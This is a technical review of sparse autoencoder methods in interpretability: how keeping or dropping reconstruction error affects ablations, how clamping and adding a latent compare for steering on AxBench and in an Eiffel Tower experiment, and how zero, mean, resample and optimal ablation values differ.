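OpenVLA failed every task with an SAE that explained 99.9% of the variance, while π0.5 was almost unaffected by one that explained 95.9%. The study attributes this to how the models produce movements. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values, so a small error can change a token's value. In most failures, the robot's movements shrank to almost nothing. The camera image then stayed the same, so the model received no new visual input that might restart movement. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which small errors disturb less. Massive activations could also be part of the explanation, since they would make the 99.9% score misleading.

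These results show why the study kept the error when it ablated latents. At layer 31 of OpenVLA, setting a single latent to zero reduced success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average when the latent was one whose activation changes at recurring moments of a task, such as a grasp. Ablating randomly chosen latents left success at 68.7%. Leaving out the error at the same layer lowers success by 33.2 percentage points even without ablation, more than the 19.2-point drop from ablation. At layer 16, success is already zero without the error, so no ablation could reduce it further.

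### What the error contains

Keeping the error may have drawbacks because much of it is systematic rather than random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) show this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected about 247,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error. On held-out activations, the map explained 15–72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was even more predictable, with 70–95% of its variance explained for most layers.

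A linear map can predict the error this well only if the SAE consistently misses some of the same directions. SAEs underestimate activations in general, and the reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this could explain only part of the predictable error. If it were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point almost exactly along x, whereas its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

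Engels and colleagues then split the error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear remainder, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear part explained about 46% of that part's variance, while the SAE for the remainder explained about 41% of the remainder's. Latents from the linear part's SAE were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable. They conclude that the linear part contains more of the concepts that the original SAE had not yet learned. At middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew with the number of active latents held fixed, so larger SAEs may never remove it.

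When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. An SAE can also explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

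The robot study trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, to predict whether an attempt at a task would succeed. On one group of tasks, the probes reached 97.6% accuracy (weighting successes and failures equally) with the original activations but 79.4% with the SAE's latents. In the other three groups, the gap was between 1.6 and 10.2 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from the difficulty of training a probe on so many latents, but it is what we would expect if the reconstruction error contained information about success.

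### Errors as nodes of a circuit

A researcher can also measure the error. Marks and colleagues searched a 70-million-parameter model for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. At each token, each latent is a possible component, or node, and so is the whole error vector.

They estimate the importance of every node in the same way. For instance, they take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers" and estimate how much the model's preference for "is" over "are" would change if the node took its value from the other prompt. Running this substitution for every node would take too long, so they approximate the effects from gradients. The circuit consists of the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. To test it, they set every node outside the circuit to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

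Marks and colleagues found that circuits with fewer than 100 nodes, including error nodes, accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement. When they removed all the errors in the residual stream, performance fell sharply, and adding more latents to the circuit could not fully restore it. Removing the errors of SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers and MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each position separately) did less damage. This is plausible because an SAE on a single output replaces only one term of the sum that makes up the residual stream and leaves the rest unchanged. Similarly, OpenVLA succeeded more often on one group of tasks when an SAE's reconstruction alone replaced an MLP's output (83%) than when it replaced the residual stream (67%).

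If an error node has a large effect, the model uses something the SAE has missed. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) labels such nodes separately in its circuits for a model that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Marks and colleagues also noticed that the errors tended to account for a smaller share of the total effect with better SAEs, so that share could serve as a measure of SAE quality.

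However, error nodes can't be interpreted. Each one also counts as a single node even though it is a whole vector, so a circuit can look small and still leave much of the computation unexplained. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a comparison with circuits of individual neurons unfair. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for using neurons instead, because the neurons inside an MLP describe its activity without error. With a better method for estimating importance, they found that about 200 neurons were enough for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on subject-verb agreement. Their neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes.

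### Interpreting an ablation

When the error is kept, a large effect is fairly easy to interpret because the intervention removes only the latent's contribution. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance on subject-verb agreement by ablating a few nodes of the circuit while leaving every error in place, so what the errors contained was not enough for the model to do the task.

The measured effect of ablating a latent may partly reflect how one particular SAE divides up the activation. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs often rebuild the dominant direction from several latents that point only partly along it. The latents' components outside that direction cancel each other, and ablating one latent breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only the component outside the dominant direction increased the loss by 88–100% as much as removing the whole latent. In GPT-2, 47 of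 the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no close match in an SAE from another training run. Keeping the reconstruction error doesn't prevent this, because the intervention subtracts the latent's contribution, f_i d_i, either way.

A small effect is harder to interpret when the error is kept. The program computes the error from the original activation, so whatever the SAE missed about a concept remains after the ablation. Both latents in the example are too weak by 0.375. If the first concept's true strength is 2.375, zero ablation leaves a strength of 0.375, or about 16%. A later layer that depends only on whether the concept is present may work as well as before, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

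Dropping the error closes this route. Setting latent 1 to zero in the reconstruction gives (2.4, 3.2), which is only latent 2's contribution. But the program also removes 0.375 of the second concept, so if the output changes, the researcher can't tell from that run alone which removal caused it.

The reconstruction-only version is most useful when the model already works well on the unedited reconstruction. The vision-language part of π0.5 is a good candidate because the model succeeds at least 95.8% of the time on reconstructions alone. Ablating single latents there with the error kept reduced success by at most 2.8 points, which could mean that no single latent matters much or that the error made up for the loss. Repeating the ablations without the error would help distinguish these explanations. If success still barely changed, the error could not explain the small effect, although other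 latents might still carry the same information.

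## Does clamping or adding steer a model better?

Two direct comparisons gave conflicting results. In the larger one, adding a latent's decoder direction scored almost twice as high as clamping the latent. The smaller one, which tested a single latent, favoured clamping. Neither comparison varied only the form of the edit, and both results are hard to explain, because the two edits are algebraically identical except at tokens where the latent is already active. Choosing better latents has changed steering scores much more than switching between clamping and adding has.

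### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* tested both clamping and adding on 500 concepts, at two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and descriptions of their latents, mostly written by language models. For each concept, the steered model answered ten general instructions at each of 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens per answer. *AxBench* used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for that concept and the other five to compute the final score.

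GPT-4o mini gave every answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero. In the table, the win rate is the share of concepts on which an edit beat ordinary addition, with ties counted as half.

| Edit | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate |
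|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Addition, other maximum | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.163 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 48.3% |
| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 | 41.6% |
| Clamping, upwards only | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 40.5% |

Strength is a factor times the latent's maximum activation, which normally comes from Neuronpedia. For the second row, the researchers instead measured the maximum on the benchmark's texts. The average of 0.088 for clamping seems to be an error, since the four scores in that row average 0.093. Using 0.093 barely changes the comparison with addition, but it puts ordinary clamping slightly ahead of the upwards-only version, and ordinary clamping is also ahead on win rate.

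All of these scores are very low, whereas asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Three grades can only combine into 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average of 0.165 under addition means that at least 83% of the answers scored zero. Under clamping, at least 90% did. With so many zeros, the two edits probably tied on many concepts, which pulls the win rate towards 50%.

The gap also depends on the model and layer. On the 2B model, clamping's score was 36–40% of addition's. On the 9B model, it was 66% at layer 20 and 86% at layer 31, where clamping's win rate was 49.2%.

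The last gap, 0.020 between addition and clamping, is too small to mean much. Upwards-only clamping differs from ordinary clamping only where the latent is already above the target. At 12 of the 14 strengths, the target is at least 1.2 times the latent's maximum activation, so the two versions should make almost identical edits if the code is correct. Yet their scores at layer 31 differ by 0.030, which is more than the gap between addition and clamping. The gaps of 0.114 and 0.090 on the 2B model are much larger and need an explanation.

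### What the algebra allows

If both programs use the same strength and nothing in the prompt activates the latent, they make the same edit at every token of the prompt. The latent's activation depends only on the text so far, because the encoder reads the activation at the edited layer and no earlier layer is edited. The two programs therefore give every possible next token the same probability until the model writes something that activates the latent.

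Correct clamping therefore can't affect whether the model starts writing such text. It can only affect what happens afterwards, by adding less than addition does. If the target is three times the latent's maximum activation, clamping adds between two and three times the maximum, while addition always adds three times. Adding less at a few tokens could matter, but it is hard to see why it would cut the score by more than half on the 2B model.

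The latent may be active more often than its label suggests. If a latent labelled "baseball" also responds to common punctuation, clamping and adding already differ at the start of the prompt. This probably happens for some of the 500 concepts, since the labels are unreliable. Even then, clamping would add less than addition at the same nominal strength, and a higher strength could make up for much of the difference.

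*AxBench* reports that small clamping factors had a similar effect to large ones, with both raising the concept score and lowering the instruction score. This is the benchmark's most puzzling result, because a weak clamp should leave most answers close to normal. Wherever the latent is inactive, a correct clamp with a factor of 0.4 is the same as weak addition, and weaker addition did less damage to instruction-following in the main experiments.

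### A possible error in the clamp

The clamping formula printed in *AxBench*, which omits the encoder's bias and nonlinearity, could explain this result. A program that follows the formula literally adds

(αm − w_i · x) d_i

where α is the factor, m is the latent's maximum activation and w_i is its encoder vector. At a token where the latent is inactive, the correct edit is αm d_i, but this version also subtracts w_i · x, which can be large.

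For example, a latent with a maximum activation of 20 and an encoder bias of −40 is inactive at a token where w_i · x is 34, because its full encoder score is 34 − 40 = −6. The next table gives the multiple of d_i that each program adds in this case at three of the benchmark's factors.

| Factor | Target | Correct clamping | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 8 | −26 |
| 1.6 | 32 | 32 | −2 |
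| 3.0 | 60 | 60 | 26 |

With the printed formula, the middle clamp barely changes the activation, while the weakest and strongest clamps move it equally far. This would explain why weak clamps hurt instruction-following as much as strong ones.

It doesn't immediately explain why weak clamps also raised the concept score, because here the weak clamp pushes away from the concept. If w_i · x were −34, the weakest clamp would add 42 d_i and push strongly towards the concept, but a factor of 1.6 would push even harder. The reported trend is an average over many concepts, and a mixture of the two cases could produce it. Weak clamps would bring out the concept for latents with negative w_i · x, where stronger clamps might push too hard, and strong clamps would bring it out for the others.

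This explanation is an inference, and the released code may apply the full encoder. *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope* (Wu, 2024), an earlier tutorial by the benchmark's first author, includes both the bias and the threshold in the encoder, which is some reason to think the released code does too. However, correct clamping would leave the effect of weak clamps unexplained, so I think an error of this kind is more likely than the notation alone would suggest.

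One way to check that a clamping program and an adding program differ in nothing else is to run both with the same strength and random seed on a prompt that doesn't activate the latent. Apart from rounding, they should produce identical text until the latent first becomes active. If the texts differ earlier, the programs differ in some other way too.

### Strength grids and mismatched SAEs

The range of strengths may also have put clamping at a disadvantage. Clamping was tested at 14 factors from 0.4 to 100, five of them 10 or higher. The plots for addition cover a much narrower range, with marks at 0.3, 1 and 3. If good clamps also lie at low factors, the search for them was coarser. Between 2 and 10, for instance, clamping was tested only at 3, 4, 6 and 8. A coarse search can lower the score by missing a narrow range of good strengths, but it can't cause a weak clamp to have the effect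 of a strong one.

Another possible cause is a mismatch between the SAE and the model. For the 2B model, *AxBench* used SAEs trained on the base model because none were available for the chat version. The encoder may therefore activate a latent in the wrong places when applied to the chat model. This would affect clamping but not addition, which doesn't use the encoder once the strength is set. The gap was indeed much larger on the 2B model than on the 9B model, for which the benchmark lists an SAE trained on the chat version.

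But the two models also differ in size, and the benchmark didn't vary the SAE separately. Gemma Scope includes SAEs for both the base and chat versions of the 9B model, so a researcher could test this by clamping the same concepts with each. If the mismatch is responsible, clamping should perform worse relative to addition with the base model's SAE than with the chat model's.

### The Eiffel Tower experiment

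Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, reached the opposite conclusion about clamping. Louapre was trying to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic used an SAE to make its model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every conversation. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a layer 15 latent that responds to the Eiffel Tower. This latent is active on 0.007% of tokens, and its highest recorded activation is 4.77.

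Louapre first tuned addition on 50 prompts. The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer, or about twice the latent's highest activation. The range of usable strengths was narrow and depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model played the part of a large metal structure at a strength of 8 but produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11 but showed no obvious effect at 8.

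On 400 prompts, addition at its best strength scored 1.03 for including the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores, averaged over the prompts, was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a model that was simply told to mention the Eiffel Tower. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in *AxBench* because the model, concept, answer length and judge were different.

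Louapre then clamped the latent at the strength chosen for addition. The concept appeared more often than with addition, according to both the judge's grades and a simple search for the word "eiffel", and neither fluency nor instruction-following got worse. This looks like strong evidence for clamping, since the strength had been tuned for addition.

However, the article doesn't specify whether its clamp set the latent's own value or the activation's whole projection onto the decoder direction. It describes the method in words, but the sample code in its appendix performs addition. The clamp function described in steerkit's *Interventions*, the documentation of a steering library, sets the projection.

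If Louapre's clamp used the encoder, it differed from addition only at the rare tokens where the latent was active. All the top examples for this latent peak on "el", the last piece of "Eiffel". At a peak of 4.77, clamping would add about half as much as addition. The increase in the word "eiffel" would then be surprising, because the two edits are the same until something activates the latent.

Clamping could help the model finish writing "Eiffel". At high strengths, the model sometimes got stuck repeating "E". The latent may already be active on the first pieces of the word, in which case clamping would steer less strongly there than adding would, but Louapre's data don't test this.

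If the clamp set the projection instead, it differed from addition at almost every token, steering more strongly where the projection was negative and less strongly where it was positive. The first mention of the Eiffel Tower could then easily become more likely, but we would learn little from that result about clamping a latent through the encoder.

Louapre suggests that clamping might counteract "suppressor" features, which may cancel the added concept. This could work if the clamp uses a projection. If suppression had pushed the projection down to −3, a clamp to 10 would add 13 rather than 10. A clamp that uses the encoder never adds more than addition does at the same nominal strength, because a latent's activation never goes below zero. Both clamps read the activation at the edited layer, so they can respond to suppression in later layers only at later steps, through its effect on the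 text.

A simpler explanation is that addition was slightly too strong at some tokens. The curve used to choose the strength was very noisy, as Louapre notes, so the chosen value may not have been the best. Clamping would then help by weakening the steering where it was too strong. Checking this would require repeating the comparison at several strengths and with more than one latent.

### Better labels and better latents

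Jørgensen and Hansen used clamping throughout their reply to *AxBench*. Their program applies the full encoder, including its threshold, which makes it a clearer test of clamping than the formula printed in *AxBench*. However, they didn't run addition for comparison.

They mainly changed how latents get their labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, and looked for latents whose activity on a post predicts the tags that users gave it. They removed rare tags and latents with little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. One latent, labelled "alcohol", led the model to translate "good evening" into French correctly and then add a warning about excessive drinking.

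With these latents and labels, steering on several forums matched the score *AxBench* reports for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the two layers of the 9B model, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for adding SAE latents. Steering still did worse than prompting.

As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen clamped 100 randomly chosen latents and kept their Neuronpedia labels. The scores were roughly in line with those in *AxBench*, whose main results use addition. Correct clamping alone therefore didn't produce the improvement. The scores also didn't collapse, as they might have if clamping were inherently much worse than addition. The comparison is approximate because the layers, SAEs and choice of strengths differed.

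The improvement comes partly from choosing better latents and partly from giving them better labels. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen's method selected scored better than random ones even when they kept their Neuronpedia labels. But simpler labels also make the task easier. Prompting scored higher with the new labels too, which suggests that some of the gain is unrelated to SAEs.

Easier labels explain only part of the gain, though. The gap between steering and prompting on the concept grade was large with the Neuronpedia labels but mostly disappeared with the new ones. The judge also made mistakes in the other direction. For example, it gave a concept grade of zero to an answer about Walt Disney as a bird raised among finches and sparrows, although the label was about ornithology.

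The online leaderboard for *AxBench* shows a similar pattern. Arad and colleagues, who selected latents by their influence on the output, scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of the 9B model, for an average of 0.508. The original latents averaged 0.166 at the same layers with addition and 0.123 with clamping. The selected latents therefore scored about 0.34 higher than the original latents did with addition, eight times the difference between addition and clamping. Arad and colleagues also left out the reconstruction error, so the selection may not account for the whole increase.

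Clamping can also fail, even with good labels. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well with another public set of SAEs, Llama Scope. Louapre steered the same model with some success, so the problem may have been the SAE or the choice of latent.

### Tuning each edit separately

Comparing clamping and adding at one shared strength can favour either edit. Suppose a latent has an activation of 0 at half the tokens and 4 at the other half, and steering works best when the latent's total strength is 12 at every token. Each token scores 10 points, minus one for every unit the total is above or below 12. The table shows the total strength at the two kinds of token and the average score.

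| Nominal strength | Addition: totals | Addition: score | Clamping: totals | Clamping: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 and 12 | 8 | 8 and 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 and 14 | 8 | 10 and 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 and 16 | 8 | 12 and 12 | 10 |

Addition scores higher at a strength of 8, the two tie at 10, and clamping scores higher at 12. Only tuning the strength separately for each method shows that clamping has the higher best score here, 10 against 8. The example favours clamping because it assumes the ideal strength is the same at every token. If later layers depend on the variation between tokens, addition could have the higher best score.

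*AxBench* tuned the two edits separately and chose a strength for each concept. (The paper is clear about this, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as using one value for all latents.) But it chose each strength using only five answers. Suppose the best strength for a concept gives a non-zero score on 17% of answers, the highest rate consistent with addition's average score. All five answers would then score zero 39% of the time, making the best strength look useless. This makes the scores for both edits less reliable, and it may hurt one edit more than the other if the grids of strengths tested or the ranges of good strengths differ between them.

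Jørgensen and Hansen used more data for this choice, generating 20 answers for each latent at each of 20 strengths, from 100 to 575 in the SAE's units. They used 15 answers to choose the strength and the other five to test it, and repeated this with different splits. With 15 answers, the chance of seeing only zeros in the same example falls to 6%. Testing on separate answers also matters because the highest of 20 noisy scores is usually higher than that strength's true score.

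A fair comparison would test both edits on the same latents and prompts, with the same number of strengths and grids fine enough to cover the useful range of each. The researcher can also plot the concept score against the instruction score over all strengths, as *AxBench* does. If one edit has a higher concept score at every instruction score, it is better on these two measures, regardless of the units used for its strength.

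## Should an ablated latent be set to zero, to its mean or to another value?

Setting a latent to zero and setting it to its mean are almost the same edit if the latent is inactive at nearly every token, but they differ a lot if it is active at a large share of tokens. Zero ablation removes everything the latent adds, whereas mean ablation removes only its variation around its average. Setting the latent below zero does more than remove its contribution, so if the output changes only at negative values, the experiment doesn't show that the latent's normal contribution matters.

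### Four replacement values

Each ablation in this section clamps the latent to a replacement value c and keeps the error term. The program does this by adding (c − f_i) d_i to the activation, and the methods differ only in their choice of c.

| Ablation | Replacement value c | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How the output changes without the latent's contribution |
| Mean | The latent's average over a reference set | How much the output depends on the latent's variation around that average |
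| Resample | The latent's value on another input | How the output changes when the value comes from a different input |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the model's predictions least | How well the model can do if the latent never varies |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a component's value with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to those of the full model. They usually find this constant by starting from the average value and adjusting it by gradient descent. Resampling from a random input can't do better on average, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, and an average is never lower than the lowest value in it.

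That argument doesn't apply to resampling from a matched prompt, such as "The teachers" for "The teacher". The latent's value on the matched prompt still reflects everything the two prompts share, so the edit tests only what depends on the difference between them.

The methods differ most for a latent that never varies. If a latent has the value 5 at every token, zero ablation subtracts 5 d_i everywhere, while the other three methods change nothing. Such a latent acts as a fixed offset, and only zero ablation includes that offset in the latent's effect.

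### A sparse latent and a dense latent

Suppose one latent is active at 0.1% of tokens and has the value 5 whenever it is active. Its mean over all tokens is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. A second latent also has the value 5 when active, but it is active at 60% of tokens, so its mean is 3. The table shows how much each method changes each latent.

| Latent and token | Zero | Mean | Resample from a random token |
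|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse latent, active | −5 | −4.995 | −5 in 99.9% of draws, otherwise 0 |
| Sparse latent, silent | 0 | +0.005 | 0 in 99.9% of draws, otherwise +5 |
| Dense latent, active | −5 | −2 | −5 in 40% of draws, otherwise 0 |
| Dense latent, silent | 0 | +3 | +5 in 60% of draws, otherwise 0 |

Mean ablation is the same as zero ablation followed by adding the mean times d_i at every token. This addition moves each activation by 0.005 units for the sparse latent, which is unlikely to affect anything, and by 3 units for the dense latent. Where the dense latent is active, mean ablation therefore removes only 40% of its contribution.

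Mean ablation changes the dense latent less overall, with an average squared change per token of 6, compared with 15 for zero ablation. But it changes the latent on every token, including the 40% where the latent is inactive and zero ablation has no effect. If a later layer responds to whether the latent is active at all, setting it to 3 on an inactive token could trigger that response where it would normally be absent.

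The increases and decreases under mean ablation can also cancel. Suppose a score of the model's output always equals the dense latent's activation. Zero ablation lowers the average score by 3. Mean ablation lowers the score by 2 at 60% of tokens and raises it by 3 at the rest, so the average doesn't change, even though the score depends entirely on this latent. With mean ablation, it is therefore safer to measure a loss, or the size of the change on each input, than to average signed changes.

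The means of sparse latents are tiny, but they can add up when an experiment ablates thousands of latents at once. If the experiment keeps the error term, setting every latent to zero leaves only the decoder's bias and the error, while setting every latent to its mean also keeps the latents' average contribution to the reconstruction. If Marks and colleagues had used zeros instead of means in their circuit tests, the circuit would also have had to work without the average contribution of everything outside it.

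Optimal ablation can give another value. Suppose the loss at each token grows with the square of the change in the latent. If all tokens are equally sensitive, the best constant for the dense latent is its mean, 3. If the tokens where it is active are four times as sensitive as the others, the best constant is about 4.3. If only those tokens are sensitive, the best constant is 5 and the ablation doesn't increase the loss. That result would show that the model performs equally well without the latent's variation, but a researcher could easily misread it as evidence that the model doesn't use the latent.

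### The reference set

The effect of mean ablation depends on which texts are used to compute the mean. Suppose a biology latent has a mean activation of 0.005 on general web text and 3 on a set of biology questions. Ablating with the web-text mean sets the latent almost to zero. Ablating with the biology mean sets it to 3 everywhere, so later layers can still use it as a sign that the text is about biology, and they lose only how its activation differs between biology texts.

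The activations of real latents also depend on the text. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), a latent that responds to evolution and natural selection had a highest activation of 10.88 on a set of biology questions but 2.6 on an equally large sample of web text.

A paper should also state whether the mean includes tokens where the latent is inactive. For the sparse latent above, the mean is 0.005 over all tokens and 5 over active tokens. Setting the latent to 5 on every token would be steering rather than ablation.

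If all the prompts follow one template, a researcher can compute a separate mean for each token position. Suppose every prompt has eight tokens, and a latent always has the value 8 at the third token and 0 elsewhere. Its overall mean is 1. The three possible ablations then do very different things:

| Ablation | Change at the third token | Change at each other token |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −8 | 0 |
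| Overall mean | −7 | +1 |
| Position-specific mean | 0 | 0 |

Setting a latent to its mean at each token position preserves the template and removes only what differs between prompts. This helps show how a model picks the right name or number in a fixed sentence, but it can't show whether the model relies on a latent that marks the template itself.

Position-specific means are much less useful for ordinary text, where the fortieth token may be a noun in one passage and a comma in another. Over many passages, the mean at each position beyond the first few is close to the overall mean.

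### The case against zero

Researchers developed most of the arguments about ablation values while studying attention heads and neurons. A head writes a whole vector to the residual stream, and nothing in training makes zero a neutral value for that vector. If a head writes roughly the same large vector on every input, later layers have been trained only with that vector present, so setting it to zero may disrupt them even if the head carries no information about the task.

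Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the current input, and spoofing inserts misleading information. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" should continue with "John". Replacing an attention head's output with its output on a prompt about other people makes later layers lose the information about John and may also give them information about someone else. A value that never occurs in normal use can also do damage, because it can combine with the rest of the activation in ways that did not occur in training.

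Li and Janson measured how much of this harm is avoidable on such prompts. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small and compared the resulting loss with the loss under optimal ablation. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with a ranking from matched prompts that differ only in the names.

| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
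|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, using the optimal constant instead of zero would avoid almost nine-tenths of the loss that zero ablation causes. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess loss to spoofing, since the optimal constant contains no more information about the input than zero does. That is reasonable if importance means the information a component carries, but someone who wants to know what would happen without the component might count the loss of a fixed offset as a real effect.

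The choice between zero and mean ablation also affects which circuits researchers find. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) removed components that a model doesn't need for a given task. To maintain good performance, the model had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The paper's explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers.

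In convolutional networks that classify small images, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation. One possible reason is that many units in such networks output zero on a large share of images. Zero would then be an ordinary value for them, and the mean might be one they rarely take.

### Is zero an unusual value for a latent?

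Most SAE latents are more like those image units than like attention heads. A latent that is active on 0.1% of tokens is zero on the other 99.9%, so later layers usually process activations without its contribution. The main objection to zero ablation is therefore much weaker when a researcher ablates a single sparse latent.

The objection that zero is an unusual value for a latent still has some force in at least two situations. The first is a dense latent, which may rarely be zero. The second is a latent that is sparse overall but nearly always active in a particular context. For example, a latent for French text may be inactive in almost all documents but active at almost every word of a French one. Zeroing it in the middle of a French paragraph removes this signal but leaves the French words in place, a combination the model may never have processed before.

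The third is the ablation of many latents at once. Each latent may often be zero, but a token at which two hundred normally active latents are all zero could be very unusual. Mean ablation helps little if the latents are sparse, because their means are also close to zero. Resampling all of them from one other token would at least produce a combination that occurs in real text.

A latent value of zero also doesn't guarantee that the concept is absent from the activation, since some of it may remain in the SAE's error term.

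### Circuit tests under both values

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran many zero-ablation experiments and then repeated the main ones with mean ablation. They looked for circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and completing a sentence with the right name. They scored each component's importance with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

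The mean ablations set each latent to its average at the same position across altered prompts, most of which kept the original format but had a different answer. These averages came from the task being tested, even when the ablated circuit was for another task.

The table gives two results, averaged over models and tasks. Necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating a circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size, divided by the original accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated minus the accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is ablated, in percentage points.

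| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Both values lead to the same main conclusion, that circuits of neurons are specific to their task while circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks mostly aren't. The drops in accuracy under the two values are also strongly correlated (0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, 0.80–0.86 for neurons).

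Individual figures can still change a lot with the ablation value. With RelP, the specificity gap for neurons in Gemma 2 2B rose from 17.9 points under zero ablation to 29.3 under mean ablation. In the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, the necessity of the neuron circuits fell from 0.49 to 0.36. A paper that reported only one of these models could give quite a different impression depending on the value used.

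We would expect the larger gaps under mean ablation, given the reference set. Neurons that matter only for addition may have nearly constant values on science questions, so replacing those values with their averages over the same questions would change little, whereas setting them to zero may cause some general damage. Necessity should be less sensitive to such damage because it subtracts the effect of ablating a random set by the same method.

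### When the mean doesn't separate two groups

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) chose zero over the mean because of a pilot experiment with mean ablation. They were studying attention heads that become part of a model's circuits after training on mathematical reasoning. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mean-ablating five of these reasoning heads lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50. Mean-ablating five heads from the original model's circuits instead lowered it by about the same amount.

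They argue that a good reference set is hard to build for open-ended mathematics, because prompts differ in length, content and stage of reasoning. This is plausible, but the lack of separation between the two groups doesn't prove that mean ablation failed, since the groups may matter about equally for these problems.

The zero-ablation results don't clearly separate the two groups of heads any better. On the same benchmark, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing the original model's heads lowered it to 53.0. The heads expected to matter for reasoning therefore mattered less on this benchmark, though they mattered more on two other sets of problems. The unablated score also differed by about 6 points between the pilot and the main experiment, which is as large as the difference between the two groups.

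Another result shows how hard zero ablation can be to interpret. When Park and colleagues zeroed heads from the circuits for a trivia task, the small model scored zero on all four benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. In a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing trivia heads raised the score on one set of problems from 40.0 to 50.0. The small model's trivia heads may do something essential for all text, or zeroing them may have disrupted later layers. Mean ablation of the same heads would help distinguish these explanations.

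Park and colleagues treat a large drop after removing the heads completely only as evidence that the model needs them, not as a precise measure of what they do in normal use.

### Comparisons on latents

Few studies directly compare zero and mean ablation on SAE latents. Most of the SAE studies discussed so far use zero. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for example, subtracts f_i d_i from the residual stream for each latent in a chosen set. Marks and colleagues instead use averages to test their circuits of latents, but Li and Subramani, who follow their approach in Gemma 2 2B, set latents to zero and keep the error fixed. Li and Subramani repeated their tests on heads and neurons with mean ablation, but did not repeat their tests on latents.

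One of Li and Subramani's results on latents shows when zero ablation is the better choice. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, 256 latents each appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. Setting all 256 to zero left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the latents most important to each example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12–20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template and that the latents that determine the name differ between examples.

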